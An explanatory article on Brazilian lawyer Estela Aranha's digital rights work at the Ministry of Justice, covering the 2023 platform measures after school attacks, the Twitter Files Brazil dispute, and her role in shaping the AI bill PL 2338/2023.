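# Estela Aranha and digital rights policy at Brazil's Ministry of Justice

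## Who is Estela Aranha, and what posts has she held?

Estela Aranha is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in data protection, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 she has been a judge of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), Brazil's highest electoral court. From January 2023 until early 2024 she led digital rights policy at the Ministry of Justice and Public Security under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. She has worked on AI in several posts. In 2022 she sat on the Commission of Jurists, the group of legal experts whose draft became the country's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023. She then spoke for the ministry on that bill in the Senate, joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and in 2026 ruled on AI-made campaign material at the TSE.

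### Data protection and the bar association

Amantéa (2026), in *Quem é a ministra do TSE que provocou cancelamento do debate*, a profile for the conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo, reports that Aranha earned a law degree at the University of São Paulo and went on to practice digital law. Her clients included Lindbergh Farias, a politician from Lula's Workers' Party (PT). She also chaired the data protection commissions of the Brazilian bar association (OAB) in its Rio de Janeiro section and at its Federal Council. These commissions study new laws and write opinions for the profession, but have no public authority. The new law at the time was the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection statute.

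Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, and most of it took effect in September 2020. It applies to companies and public bodies. Anyone who handles personal data needs one of the legal grounds in the statute, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. People have the right to see, correct and in some cases delete the data an organisation holds about them. The national data protection authority (ANPD) enforces the law and can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

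One article of the LGPD already applies to AI. It allows someone refused credit by a fully automated system, for example, to request a review of the decision and an explanation of the criteria behind it. A 2019 change removed the requirement that a human carry out the review. The law does not cover data that the state processes solely for public security or criminal investigation, or systems that use no personal data, and it does not classify AI systems by the harm they could do. An AI law would have to fill those gaps.

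Aranha was a member of the Senate's Commission of Jurists, which worked on a draft law on artificial intelligence throughout 2022. She later joined a second Senate commission, whose task was to update the Civil Code for new technologies. The International Association of Privacy Professionals lists both roles in *Estela Aranha*, its speaker profile for a 2024 conference.

### What the Ministry of Justice can do about technology

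Flávio Dino took over the Ministry of Justice on 2 January 2023. Cleber Toledo's news report on the ceremony, *Flávio Dino assume comando do Ministério da Justiça*, named Aranha as the member of his team who would coordinate digital rights. The ministry had no unit of that name yet, and she worked as special adviser to the minister. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) still gave her that title on 26 October 2023, when it listed the people António Guterres had just appointed to advise him on AI.

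Most of the ministry's work is outside digital policy. It oversees the Federal Police and the Federal Highway Police, coordinates public security with the states, and combats drug trafficking, corruption and money laundering. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 11.348, de 1º de janeiro de 2023* (2023), which sets out the ministry's structure, also makes it responsible for defending consumer rights. Its power over technology companies comes from these older duties. The consumer secretariat can open cases and impose fines under consumer law, the Federal Police can investigate online crimes, and the minister can issue orders on how the ministry will apply existing statutes. Aranha's disputes with online platforms in 2023 involved these powers.

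The ministry cannot legislate. To impose a duty on companies that no statute contains, it has to persuade Congress to pass a law or judges to read an existing one differently. In a speech to the presidents of Brazil's state courts on 10 November 2023, Dino asked both Congress and the judiciary to revisit the liability rules of the Marco Civil da Internet, Amazonas Virtual reported. Under that 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it.

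A bill can begin in either house of Congress, but the president's bills start in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Committees examine the bill, the first house votes on it, and it goes to the other house for revision. If the second house approves it unchanged, it goes to the president. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which makes the final decision on the amendments. The president then has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

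PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, which passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, so any changes the deputies make go back to the Senate. A ministry can't vote on the bill, but it can send officials to hearings, offer drafting and technical opinions, negotiate with the member who writes the committee's report, and advise the president on what to veto. The president can also issue a provisional measure, which takes effect as law immediately but lapses within about four months, not counting recesses, unless Congress adopts it.

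### The Secretariat of Digital Rights

Lula created the Secretariat of Digital Rights by a decree of 30 October 2023, which Dino and the management minister, Esther Dweck, also signed. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 11.759, de 30 de outubro de 2023* (2023) extended the ministry's remit to digital rights and the national policy on personal data and privacy. The decree took effect on 27 November.

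It gave the new unit six tasks:

- to advise the minister on the defence of constitutional rights online;
- to promote support for victims of digital crimes;
- to help the bodies that run policy in particular sectors;
- to propose changes to legislation;
- to coordinate the ministry's work with public, private and international organisations;
- to represent the ministry in forums on digital rights at home and abroad.

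None of these six tasks let the secretariat issue binding orders. It could not fine a company, order a post taken off the internet or write binding rules for AI developers, and four of the tasks required it to work with whichever other bodies had authority over the matter.

According to the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Relatório de Gestão 2024*, the secretariat's account of its work in 2024 and 2025, the unit had only four posts on its chart and had neither staff nor premises from 30 October 2023 to 5 March 2024. Lílian Cintra de Melo, who took charge that March, recalled in the foreword a structure that "existed only on paper". She and her team had some interest in stressing how little they inherited, but the dates are precise and fit a decree that came into force only at the end of November. The dates don't cover any work Aranha did from the minister's own office, where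 she had been working on digital rights since January.

It is less clear when she became secretary. A text from the Amazonas state court's press office, carried by Amazonas Virtual, called her national secretary of digital rights at the event of 10 November 2023, more than two weeks before the decree took effect. Amantéa wrote that she headed the secretariat from 2023 but gave no month. OpenSanctions' *Estela Aranha*, a copy of the federal comptroller's list of office-holders, records her as a secretary at the ministry but gives no dates. The IAPP still introduced her as special adviser in 2024.

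These descriptions can be reconciled. Aranha was in charge of digital rights as special adviser from the start of the government and became secretary in the last months of 2023. She is very unlikely to have legally held the office before 27 November, whatever people called her at public events. The IAPP profile is probably an out-of-date biography. Newspapers still call her "national secretary", but that title is an anachronism, since the unit became a national secretariat only in July 2025. She led the unit for little more than four months, even counting from the day Lula signed the decree to the day her successor took over, and spent most of her time at the ministry as an adviser.

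Aranha left after a change of minister. Dino moved to the Supreme Court, and Ricardo Lewandowski, a retired justice of that court, replaced him on 1 February 2024. Lewandowski promised continuity in policy but changed most of the senior staff. Congresso em Foco's *Conheça a nova equipe do Ministério da Justiça* listed new holders for seven senior posts and included Cintra de Melo, as "Lilian Manoela Melo", among the new special advisers. She had worked for Lewandowski at the Supreme Court from 2021 to 2023, according to the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Currículo*. She became secretary of digital rights on 8 March.

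The most likely explanation for Aranha's exit is that the new minister, Lewandowski, wanted his own trusted aide in the post, though this is an inference. He gave two of the seven posts to people who had served under Dino. Aranha did not fall out with the government, since her next job was in the Presidency.

Cintra de Melo held the office until 2026 and also presided over the National Council for Data Protection and Privacy, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *Lílian Cintra de Melo*. She made child protection the secretariat's first priority, partly because she saw more room for consensus there. Her team became the government's main coordinator for the bill on children's online safety that Lula signed into law in September 2025. A July 2025 decree gave the secretariat national rank and two directorates, one of them for data protection, platforms and AI. Its staff grew from 4 to 45.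 The secretariat's 2024 technical analyses of PL 2338/2023 also date largely from her tenure, so the ministry's role in the bill's final months in the Senate cannot simply be credited to Aranha.

### Who else makes digital policy

Even at full strength, the secretariat handled only part of digital policy. The Presidency's communication secretariat, Secom, works on platforms and disinformation. It also coordinated the federal guide on children and screens, which involved seven ministries. The Ministry of Finance deals with competition. Its economic reform secretariat ran a public consultation in 2024 on the market power of digital platforms, and Secom and the Secretariat of Digital Rights took part.

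The Ministry of Science is responsible for AI research and investment. In March 2024 the Presidency asked the national science and technology council to draw up an AI plan, according to that month's *Boletim Cybernews* from the law firm TozziniFreire. The Ministry of Justice later contributed to the resulting programme by working on a guide to the ethical use of AI. The ANPD has been attached to the Ministry of Justice since 2023 but decides its own cases under the LGPD. In December 2024 the government also set up an interministerial committee to review its digital strategy.

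Several ministries therefore negotiate the federal position on an AI bill. An adviser in one of them can write the first draft, argue for it and defend it in public, but the Presidency may still choose a different position.

### From the Presidency to the electoral court

Aranha also moved to the Presidency. Amantéa described her post there as special adviser on AI and international relations, but didn't say when it began. *Ministra do TSE que proibiu púlpito vazio na Globo atuou com Dino* (2026), a report in the magazine Veja, also mentions a period as an adviser in the Presidency. In February 2025 she became an adviser in the office of the Superior Electoral Court's president. Five months later Lula appointed her to the court's bench.

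The court has seven full members, who are judges but are called ministers in Brazil. Three come from the Supreme Court and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law. The other two are practising lawyers, or "jurists", and Aranha holds one of these seats. For a jurist's seat, the Supreme Court sends the president a shortlist, normally of three names, and the president picks one. Unlike Supreme Court justices, jurists do not need Senate confirmation. The shortlist left Lula a real choice in 2023, when two seats fell vacant together. The Supreme Court sent him the names of two men and two women, and he chose the two men, Congresso em Foco reported. For another vacancy later that year, all three candidates on the list were women, according to Rodrigues (2023).

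According to Amantéa, Aranha reached her own shortlist with the support of Dino and Edinho Silva, the national president of the PT. Dino, her former minister, was by then a justice of the Supreme Court, which drew up the list. Amantéa also recalled that Aranha had publicly declared her vote for Lula in 2022 and had made small donations to candidates of the PT and PSOL, another left-wing party, in 2004, 2018 and 2022. Candidates for the jurists' seats commonly have political contacts, since a politician makes the final choice, but few have gone from advising a president to judging his re-election campaign in so short a time.

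Her first two-year term runs from 1 August 2025 to 1 August 2027, according to *Justices*, the TSE's list of members. A jurist may serve a second term. By November 2026 she was the only woman on the court, according to Gazeta Digital's *Ministra do TSE relata ataques misóginos em razão de votos*. At a session on 26 November she said she had received misogynistic insults and death threats over her votes. Mendes (2026), in *Ministra do TSE relata ataques*, reported her complaint that her colleagues had shown no solidarity and that "nobody cares".

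## What did she do about online platforms at the ministry?

Aranha's best-documented work on platforms began with a wave of school attacks in early 2023. On 27 March, a thirteen-year-old stabbed a teacher to death at a school in Vila Sônia, a district of São Paulo. On 5 April, a man killed four children at a daycare centre in Blumenau, in southern Brazil. Researchers at the University of Campinas counted 23 attacks on Brazilian schools since 2002, ten of them in 2022 and 2023, according to *Relatório sobre a comunidade brasileira de glorificação de assassinos, atiradores escolares* (Schurig, 2023), a study of TikTok and Twitter accounts that celebrated the killers. Threats of new attacks spread quickly online, and many parents kept their children at home.

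### The dispute with Twitter

The government responded with Operation Safe School, which Aranha helped coordinate with other departments of the ministry and the Federal Police. She described it a year later in an interview with Mier (2024), *Brazilian lawyer exposes deceit at heart of "Twitter Files"*. She said the ministry's analysts had found neo-Nazi groups urging teenagers to attack other pupils on 20 April, Hitler's birthday and the anniversary of the Columbine school massacre. In some cities, only a fifth of pupils went to school in the week before that date.

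On 6 April the ministry joined the first meeting of an interministerial group on school violence. It also planned to spend 150 million reais on school patrols, according to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper. The newspaper said Aranha would lead a further meeting, which was probably the one with the platforms. On 9 April the ministry asked Twitter to remove 270 accounts and TikTok to remove two, the local news site Itabira Online reported.

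The meeting took place on 10 April, the day a student in Manaus wounded a teacher and two pupils with a knife. YouTube, Meta, Twitter, Kwai, TikTok, WhatsApp and Google attended, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. The ministry asked them to remove profiles and posts about the massacres and the people who committed them.

Aranha recalled telling Twitter's representatives about profiles that used the names and faces of real school attackers. Some had posted videos that set footage of massacres to songs about shooting children. A representative answered that this did not break the company's terms of use. She said Twitter changed its policy and cooperated after Dino and many of its users objected.

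The Resource Centre also reported Twitter's refusal, but the details of the conversation depend on Aranha's memory. She gave them to a sympathetic outlet a year later, during a new dispute involving the same company.

Dino replied to Twitter that a company's terms of use could not override Brazilian law. He cited the Statute of the Child and Adolescent, which restricts the exposure of minors who suffer or commit violence. Brasil de Fato reported that he would order a Federal Police inquiry into the companies' conduct if they did not cooperate. He could not order a platform to delete an account.

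A speaker at a hearing on 19 April, in a transcript published by the Senado Federal (2023), quoted the ministry's figures for the ten days after the Blumenau attack:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| People arrested or detained | 225 |
| Adolescents and adults summoned to give statements | 694 |
| Searches and seizures | 155 |
| Cases under investigation | 1,224 |
| Profiles removed by platforms | 756 |
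| Reports received through the official channel | 7,473 |

Aranha later put the total at 360 arrests, which is plausible because the operation continued after those ten days. She also said that most of those caught with weapons and detailed plans belonged to secret neo-Nazi groups. None of the figures shows how many attacks the operation prevented, how many arrests led to convictions, or how many of the 756 profiles contained actual threats.

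### Portaria 351/2023

Dino signed a ministerial order, Portaria 351/2023, on 12 April, and it took effect the next day. The order does not mention Aranha. She probably contributed to it, given her post and her work on the operation, but how much of the text came from her is unknown.

The Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP Nº 351, de 12 de abril de 2023* (2023) sets out the legal argument in its preamble. Platforms are suppliers of a service rather than neutral carriers of other people's posts, because they decide what each user sees and profit from those decisions. Consumer law requires suppliers to make their services safe, so a platform that helps to spread incitement to attack schools may have failed in its own duty of care, regardless of the responsibility of whoever wrote the post.

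The ministry used this reasoning to get around the court-order rule in the Marco Civil da Internet. It read that rule together with the Constitution, consumer law and the child protection statute, and concluded that the Marco Civil did not release platforms from a duty to prevent the spread of flagrantly illegal content.

Two of the ministry's secretariats had to carry out the order:

- The consumer secretariat, Senacon, had to open cases against platforms that might have breached their duty of care, and demand reports on what they were doing to limit the content.
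- Senacon also had to ask platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as children's access to unsuitable material and the viral spread of violent extremism. The companies had to explain how their recommendation algorithms and moderation affected those risks.
- The public security secretariat, Senasp, had to coordinate the sharing of data that could identify the people who posted the content. It also had to advise platforms to block new profiles from internet addresses already linked to it.
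- Senasp had to set up a database of illegal images, links and other material, with digital fingerprints that would help platforms to find copies automatically.

In a grave and objectively demonstrated threat to public security, the ministry could also impose "crisis protocols" on the platforms.

The published order does not require companies to remove violent content immediately when the authorities ask, although Congresso em Foco reported that it did. It sets no deadline for removals and creates no fines. It leaves penalties to the bodies that already had the power to impose them. Under the Consumer Code, these penalties can include fines and a temporary suspension of business. The time pressure came from Senacon, whose head, Wadih Damous, sent the platforms notices with a 72-hour deadline on 13 April.

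Eduardo Girão, a senator from the right-wing Novo party, proposed a legislative decree to suspend the order. Congress can use such decrees when the executive exceeds its power to regulate. According to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Decreto Legislativo n° 132, de 2023* (2023), two senators had served as the proposal's rapporteur, and it was waiting for a new one in March 2025.

The legal objection is serious. Consumer law gave Senacon good grounds to investigate how a company ran its service, but a general duty of safety is a weak basis for detailed obligations on algorithms and systemic risk. The clause on user data is even harder to defend. It cites a provision of the Marco Civil that lets certain authorities obtain a user's name, parentage and address without a court order. But the clause also covers data that identify the device behind a connection, for which the Marco Civil generally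 requires a court order.

Itabira Online reported that Dino presented the order as the first clear set of rules for holding companies responsible, after years in which they had called themselves neutral. He had outside support from Flávia Lefèvre, a consumer and digital rights lawyer, who told Itabira Online that the platforms were breaking their existing duty to provide a safe environment and that the content at issue was unequivocally illegal.

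Dino said the government would not accept free expression as a "shield for crime". Lula argued on 18 April that people could not do on social networks what society prohibits elsewhere, according to Correio Braziliense's *Lula* (2023). That argument works well for a video that threatens to shoot children, but less well for a post whose legality is in doubt, because someone still has to decide whether it is legal, and under the Marco Civil that was usually a judge. The order made such doubtful cases less likely by limiting Senacon's cases to content that encouraged or glorified school attacks.

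### The Fake News bill and the action against Google

PL 2630/2020, widely known as the "Fake News bill", would have put a duty of care into law. The Senate passed a version in 2020. In March 2023, Dino announced that his ministry was preparing legislation on social networks, and the government then took its proposals to Orlando Silva, the deputy who was rewriting the bill in the Chamber.

Silva's late-April version required large platforms to assess systemic risks and act against listed kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, attacks on democracy and crimes against children. A platform could be liable for damage caused by paid content. During a declared emergency, it could also be liable for users' posts if it had neglected its duty of care. Portaria 351 already contained risk assessments and crisis protocols, so the ministry had begun to apply parts of this model in one field before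 Congress voted on it.

Amantéa places Aranha's appointment within the government's wider effort to regulate platforms. In the interview with Mier, Aranha explained her position by arguing that freedom of expression in Brazil has the same rank as other fundamental rights, so it has limits where it infringes them, and any restriction must be proportionate. In the United States, by contrast, it ranks above most other rights.

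Critics considered the bill a threat to that freedom. Shellenberger (2024) argued in *Brazil's Crackdown On Free Speech*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, that it "would have created steep financial penalties" for companies that refused to censor false news. This exaggerates the bill, whose duties concerned listed types of illegal content. But a company that risks a penalty for leaving a post online, and none for deleting it, has a reason to delete lawful posts too.

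The Chamber voted on 25 April to fast-track the bill and planned the main vote for 2 May. On 1 May, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to a company article against the bill, with a warning that the bill could increase confusion about what was true or false. On 2 May, Senacon ordered Google to label the message as advertising and publish a notice about its commercial interest in the matter, with a fine of 1 million reais for each hour it failed to comply. Google took the link down and denied having manipulated its search results.

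Damous argued that Google had presented its own lobbying as neutral information, while the Consumer Code requires companies to make advertising recognisable. The opposing argument was that Google had as much right as anyone to campaign against a bill, and that the ministry punishing the campaign wanted the bill to pass. Demanding a label is easy to justify under the Code, but a compulsory notice backed by a fine of that size on the day of a vote looks much more like political pressure.

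The vote did not take place. Silva asked for more time, and Arthur Lira, the Chamber's president, took the bill off the agenda. On 9 April 2024, Lira abandoned Silva's text and announced a working group to write a new one. The date comes from *Complexo Industrial da Censura*, a set of slides for a Senate hearing (Ágape, Bicudo, Lavor and colleagues, 2024).

### Twitter Files Brazil

By then Aranha had left the ministry and was in a public dispute over other claims about platforms. On 3 April 2024 the American journalist Michael Shellenberger published internal emails from Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in 2022 and renamed X. He worked with the Brazilian journalists David Ágape and Eli Vieira and called the series "Twitter Files Brazil". According to Fortune (2024), the central allegation was that Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who also presided over the Superior Electoral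 Court, had tried to turn the platform's moderation policies against supporters of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro.

One claim was that Moraes and other officials had threatened to prosecute Twitter's lawyer in Brazil for withholding users' private data. Aranha recognised the case and replied on X on 9 April with excerpts from the court's decision. The threat had come from state prosecutors in São Paulo, who wanted data on a suspected leader of the PCC, Brazil's largest criminal organisation. The case had nothing to do with Moraes or the Supreme Court. She accused the journalists of joining excerpts about unrelated cases "to create a narrative" (Global Voices, *On X, Elon Musk pushes a campaign against a Brazilian Supreme Court*, 2024).

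Shellenberger published a correction on 11 April. "I don't have proof of Moraes trying to criminally charge X's attorney", he wrote, according to IJNet's *How the "Twitter Files" spread disinformation on Brazil's Supreme Court* (2024). He also apologised for the mistake.

Ágape answered Aranha at a Senate hearing the same day. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital* (2024), he admitted an "imprecision" in one of Shellenberger's posts, but accused her of reducing the whole investigation to that case. He also said she had left out that Twitter won at first instance and on appeal. The appeal judge had criticised the prosecutor for trying to impose an obligation that did not exist, and held that requests for constitutionally protected private data required prior judicial review.

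Aranha was right about the São Paulo case, and her correction removed one of the most serious accusations against Moraes. Ágape's complaint about the omission is also fair, because the ruling supported Twitter's position on privacy. The ruling is also awkward for the ministry, whose 2023 order had sought identifying data from platforms.

The correction did not affect other material, such as Ágape's statement to the senators that the electoral court had given Twitter five days to identify the first people to post a particular hashtag and hand over their internet addresses. Aranha responded more generally, in the interview with Mier, that Shellenberger was judging Brazilian decisions by American law. Brazil has strict campaign rules, and its judges can order precautionary measures that no statute specifically lists. But Global Voices noted that two leading Brazilian newspapers, Folha de São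 Paulo and O Estado de São Paulo, had also published editorials against some of Moraes's decisions, including the suspension of accounts.

She also told Mier that Musk and Shellenberger were "working hand in hand" to strengthen the far right and influence elections, but offered no evidence of coordination. Shellenberger told the Senate that Musk had not known he was going to publish.

Testifying in Washington on 7 May, Shellenberger repeated his wider claim that Moraes had illegally demanded private data and banned journalists and politicians from platforms, but he did not repeat the claim about the lawyer. The bodies he accused of censorship included a Digital Policies Secretariat "linked to the Ministry of Justice", though that unit belonged to Secom, in the Presidency.

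IJNet's article, which is highly critical of Shellenberger, argued that the files gave right-wing politicians a reason to block the platform bill. The files may have helped end the bill, since Lira dropped the text six days after their publication, but it had already been stalled for eleven months.

### The 2025 ruling and the child protection law

Congress had left the question open, and on 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that the Marco Civil's liability rule was partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they fail to remove it after being notified, even without a court order. Liability for defamation and other offences against honour still requires a court order. The court presumes that platforms are liable for paid content and artificial distribution by bots. Platforms must also act against the mass circulation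 of especially serious content, such as terrorism, incitement to suicide and child sexual abuse, and are liable for a systemic failure to do so.

The ruling gave platforms a duty of care much like the one the ministry had asserted in 2023. Dino, by then a justice, voted with the majority. Aranha, an adviser at the electoral court, had no vote. Edson Fachin was among the three dissenters, but a year later he too called it essential to demand responsibility from platforms, according to Jornal de Brasília's *É fundamental exigir responsabilidade das plataformas digitais, aponta Fachin* (2026).

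Congress did pass a law on children's safety online, which Lula signed on 17 September 2025. It covers digital services that minors are likely to use. Sites with adult content must verify users' ages by a more reliable method than self-declaration, and social networks must link the accounts of under-16s to a parent or guardian. The law also bans advertising based on profiles of children. The data protection authority enforces the law, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 10% of their revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. The ministry worked on the bill mainly under Aranha's successor, Cintra de Melo.

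## How did she influence the AI bill and the government's position on it?

Aranha helped draft PL 2338/2023 on the Commission of Jurists in 2022, defended it for the Ministry of Justice in 2023, and returned to the Senate in 2024 to work on it as an outside expert. Her influence is clearest at the start, because the Commission's draft became the bill. The Senate later weakened several of the rights she had defended.

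### The Commission of Jurists' draft

Congress already had an AI bill, PL 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021. Its ten articles listed principles and imposed few specific duties. Aranha told senators in 2024 that she had followed the subject in the Chamber since 2021. When the bill reached the Senate, she said, "we" asked its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, for a meeting the week he was appointed. By her account, this began the process that led to the Commission.

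Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up the 18-member Commission in 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Pacheco filed the Commission's draft as a bill under his own name in May 2023. As a member, Aranha is a co-author of the draft, but no known record attributes particular clauses to her, and Mendes had the larger formal role.

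### What the bill does

The bill that Pacheco (2023) filed, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, combines risk-based and rights-based regulation of AI. Under risk-based regulation, a company's duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. Rights-based regulation gives the people affected by AI rights such as the right to an explanation.

The 2023 bill required suppliers to assess the risk of every system before putting it on the market. There were three possible results:

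- The bill banned systems with excessive risk. These included systems that manipulate people subliminally into harming themselves, exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, or let the state rank citizens by a general social score. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission.
- It listed 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. Companies could sell and use these systems but had to test them, document them and reduce bias.
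- All other systems had lighter duties, mainly on transparency, data management and security.

Under the bill, the supplier of software that ranks job applicants would classify it as high-risk and commission an impact assessment from experts able to work independently. They would identify likely harms, propose ways to reduce them and keep monitoring the system, and the company would publish their conclusions. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request a human review. If the system caused her unlawful harm, she could claim compensation without proving fault. For systems outside the high-risk list, the law would presume fault unless the company disproved it.

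The government would choose an authority to enforce the law. The authority could add uses to the high-risk list, suspend a system or impose fines up to the LGPD's maximum.

### Her testimony of 26 October 2023

Aranha spoke to the Senate AI committee a few hours before the UN launched the advisory body she was joining. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023), three senators attended the hearing and eleven members were absent. The minutes leave out Gomes, by then the committee's rapporteur, who opened the session and gave Aranha the floor.

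She began by noting that the UN, the G7 and Britain were all working on AI rules, so the demand for regulation was not unique to Brazil, according to the transcript in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). She said governments had mostly held back during the first wave of digitalisation and now saw a need for rules.

Aranha's main argument was that the law had to turn principles into compulsory requirements for building and using AI. Everyone agreed on human rights, transparency, non-discrimination and human autonomy, she argued, but a developer could endorse them all and change nothing. She noted that courts in different countries interpret principles such as freedom of expression differently. She wanted a general law to guarantee basic rights, with more detailed rules for each sector and some self-regulation.

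Aranha then defended the Commission's decision to combine risk-based and rights-based regulation. She described it as something "we" had done, so she was representing the ministry while defending a draft she had helped write. She argued that the European Union's AI Act, still under negotiation at the time, did not need to create such rights because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contained many of them, including human review, while Brazil had no equivalent set.

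This was only partly true, since the LGPD already gave people some rights over fully automated decisions, though not the right to a human reviewer. The bill also went further than the GDPR, the European law she used for comparison. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly concern those made without meaningful human involvement, while the bill also covered recommendations and predictions that a person might use in making a decision.

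She connected the rights in the bill to older legal principles:

- Prior information protects the free development of personality, since people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Explanation and contestation protect due process and human autonomy.
- Non-discrimination extends the right to equality to apparently neutral criteria that put a group at a disadvantage. Aranha said that machine learning tends to produce such bias unless someone corrects it.
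- "Reasonable inference" protects people from conclusions based on unsuitable data, unreliable statistics or a failure to consider them as individuals.

The last of these is the least familiar. A lender's system might rate a woman as a bad risk because many of her neighbours have defaulted. All the data could be accurate, so a right to correct errors would not help her. She would need to challenge the inference from her neighbours' behaviour to her own. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed a similar right in 2019. The bill did not use the name, but it let people contest decisions based on unreasonable inferences, and Aranha followed its three tests almost word for word.

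### Should every system trigger the same rights?

Earlier in the hearing, Marcela Mattiuzzo had objected to a "disconnect" between the bill's risk levels and its rights. She represented Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer and trade law, and she supported risk-based regulation. But the bill gave people affected by any AI system the same rights, whatever the system's risk, and did not explain how to adapt those rights.

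Aranha replied that rights apply regardless of a system's risk category, but that the effort needed to respect them should match the system's impact. She gave the example of a worker whose pay, hiring and dismissal depend on an algorithm. The algorithm has in effect become the employment contract, so the worker must be able to know how much a job will pay. A system with less effect on someone's life would not need to be as transparent.

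The bill's text supported Aranha's position on some rights. It let people contest a decision or request human review only if the decision had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. It required a human to make the final decision only where the result could be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. Mattiuzzo was therefore wrong to suggest that the rights applied regardless of the stakes.

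However, she was right about explanations. The bill let anyone affected by a system request one, and the company had fifteen days to answer, with one possible extension. Read literally, this would have required a streaming service to explain why it recommended a film, what data it had used and where the data came from. Aranha described a duty that varied with impact, but the article on explanations did not make that distinction.

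Her example doesn't settle the question either, because the bill already classed AI used to manage workers as high-risk. The worker would keep the right to an explanation even if the Senate limited that right to high-risk systems. A system that can do serious damage but isn't on the high-risk list is a harder case, and credit scoring became one within months.

### Her return to the Senate in June 2024

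The 2023 bill classified credit scoring as high-risk, but by May 2024 it was no longer on the high-risk list. That month, the consumer group Idec (2024) called its absence a gap and asked Gomes to restore it.

Aranha argued for AI regulation in a debate in the full Senate on 11 June 2024. She had left the ministry by then, and the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) list her as a lawyer and member of the UN advisory body. She rejected the claim that it was too early to regulate, saying that generative AI could irreversibly harm authors and the creative industries within a year. She also argued that rules would help the market by giving customers and investors more confidence in AI products. She warned that without a law, companies could sell opaque decision-making tools to courts, schools, hospitals and the police.

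She praised Gomes's latest draft but asked that it also require banks and credit bureaus to check their borrower-scoring algorithms for discrimination and correct any they find. Credit models can reinforce existing inequality, she said, by basing future opportunities on past disadvantages. She recalled that in 1974 the United States banned the use of race, sex and marital status in credit decisions. She argued that the check would not keep new lenders out of the market because financial regulation was already expensive, but she did not estimate what it would cost.

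In its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), which the researcher Fernanda Rodrigues had recommended at the 2023 hearing, the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted to ban credit scoring by AI altogether. Idec wanted it on the high-risk list. Aranha acknowledged that high-risk status had other consequences, including for liability, and settled for a compulsory check as a compromise. Such a check could reveal that a bank's model disadvantages black borrowers as a group, but it would not by itself entitle a rejected borrower to an explanation.

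### Which rights survived?

The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it five days later, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The table compares the rights Aranha defended in 2023 with the text the Senate passed.

| Right | Bill as filed, May 2023 | Text passed, December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All systems, with a detailed list of what people must learn before use | Nearly all systems, with fewer details | Kept, but simplified |
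| Explanation | All systems | High-risk systems | Narrowed |
| Contestation | Any system whose decision has legal or significant effects | High-risk systems | Narrowed |
| Human review | Any system whose decision has legal or significant effects | High-risk systems | Narrowed |
| Non-discrimination | All systems | All systems | Kept |
| Reasonable inference | A specific ground for contesting a decision | No separate clause | Dropped as a separate protection |

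The Senate therefore kept the combination of risks and rights but largely accepted Mattiuzzo's criticism. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, similarly gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. But the EU counts credit scoring as high-risk, and the Senate's text does not. A Brazilian refused a loan by an algorithm would still depend on the LGPD, the weakness that Aranha's general rights would have avoided.

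The Senate also dropped the bill's special liability rules and left most claims to the Civil Code and consumer law. It added a ban on autonomous weapons and a chapter on copyright. It put the data protection authority in charge of a national system of regulators, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported.

### Who shaped the final text?

Gomes had the most direct control. He belongs to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party and needed votes from both government and opposition. He wrote successive versions after hearing nearly 70 specialists and receiving around 200 amendments. Congresso em Foco reported in *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* that a vote planned for 3 December did not take place because both sides objected to parts of the text. They reached a deal two days later. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes removed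 some passages amid a dispute over whether AI systems should have to protect the integrity of information and combat disinformation.

Business groups also got much of what they wanted. At the June debate, Marcelo Almeida of the software association Abes complained that the bill had grown from 10 articles to 74 and that 95% of it dealt with rights, duties and obligations. He preferred a law based on principles. Rony Vainzof, representing the São Paulo trade federation Fecomercio-SP, argued that data protection and consumer law already covered most of the harms. He asked the Senate to delete both the right to human involvement in decisions by any system and the duty to assess every system's risk in advance.

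The final text limits human review to high-risk systems. It also makes the preliminary assessment voluntary, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) later asked the Chamber to make it compulsory again. On both points the Senate moved towards Vainzof's position and away from the draft Aranha had defended. Others also asked for these changes, so the match does not show that his speech caused them, and the same caution applies when judging the influence of Aranha's speeches.

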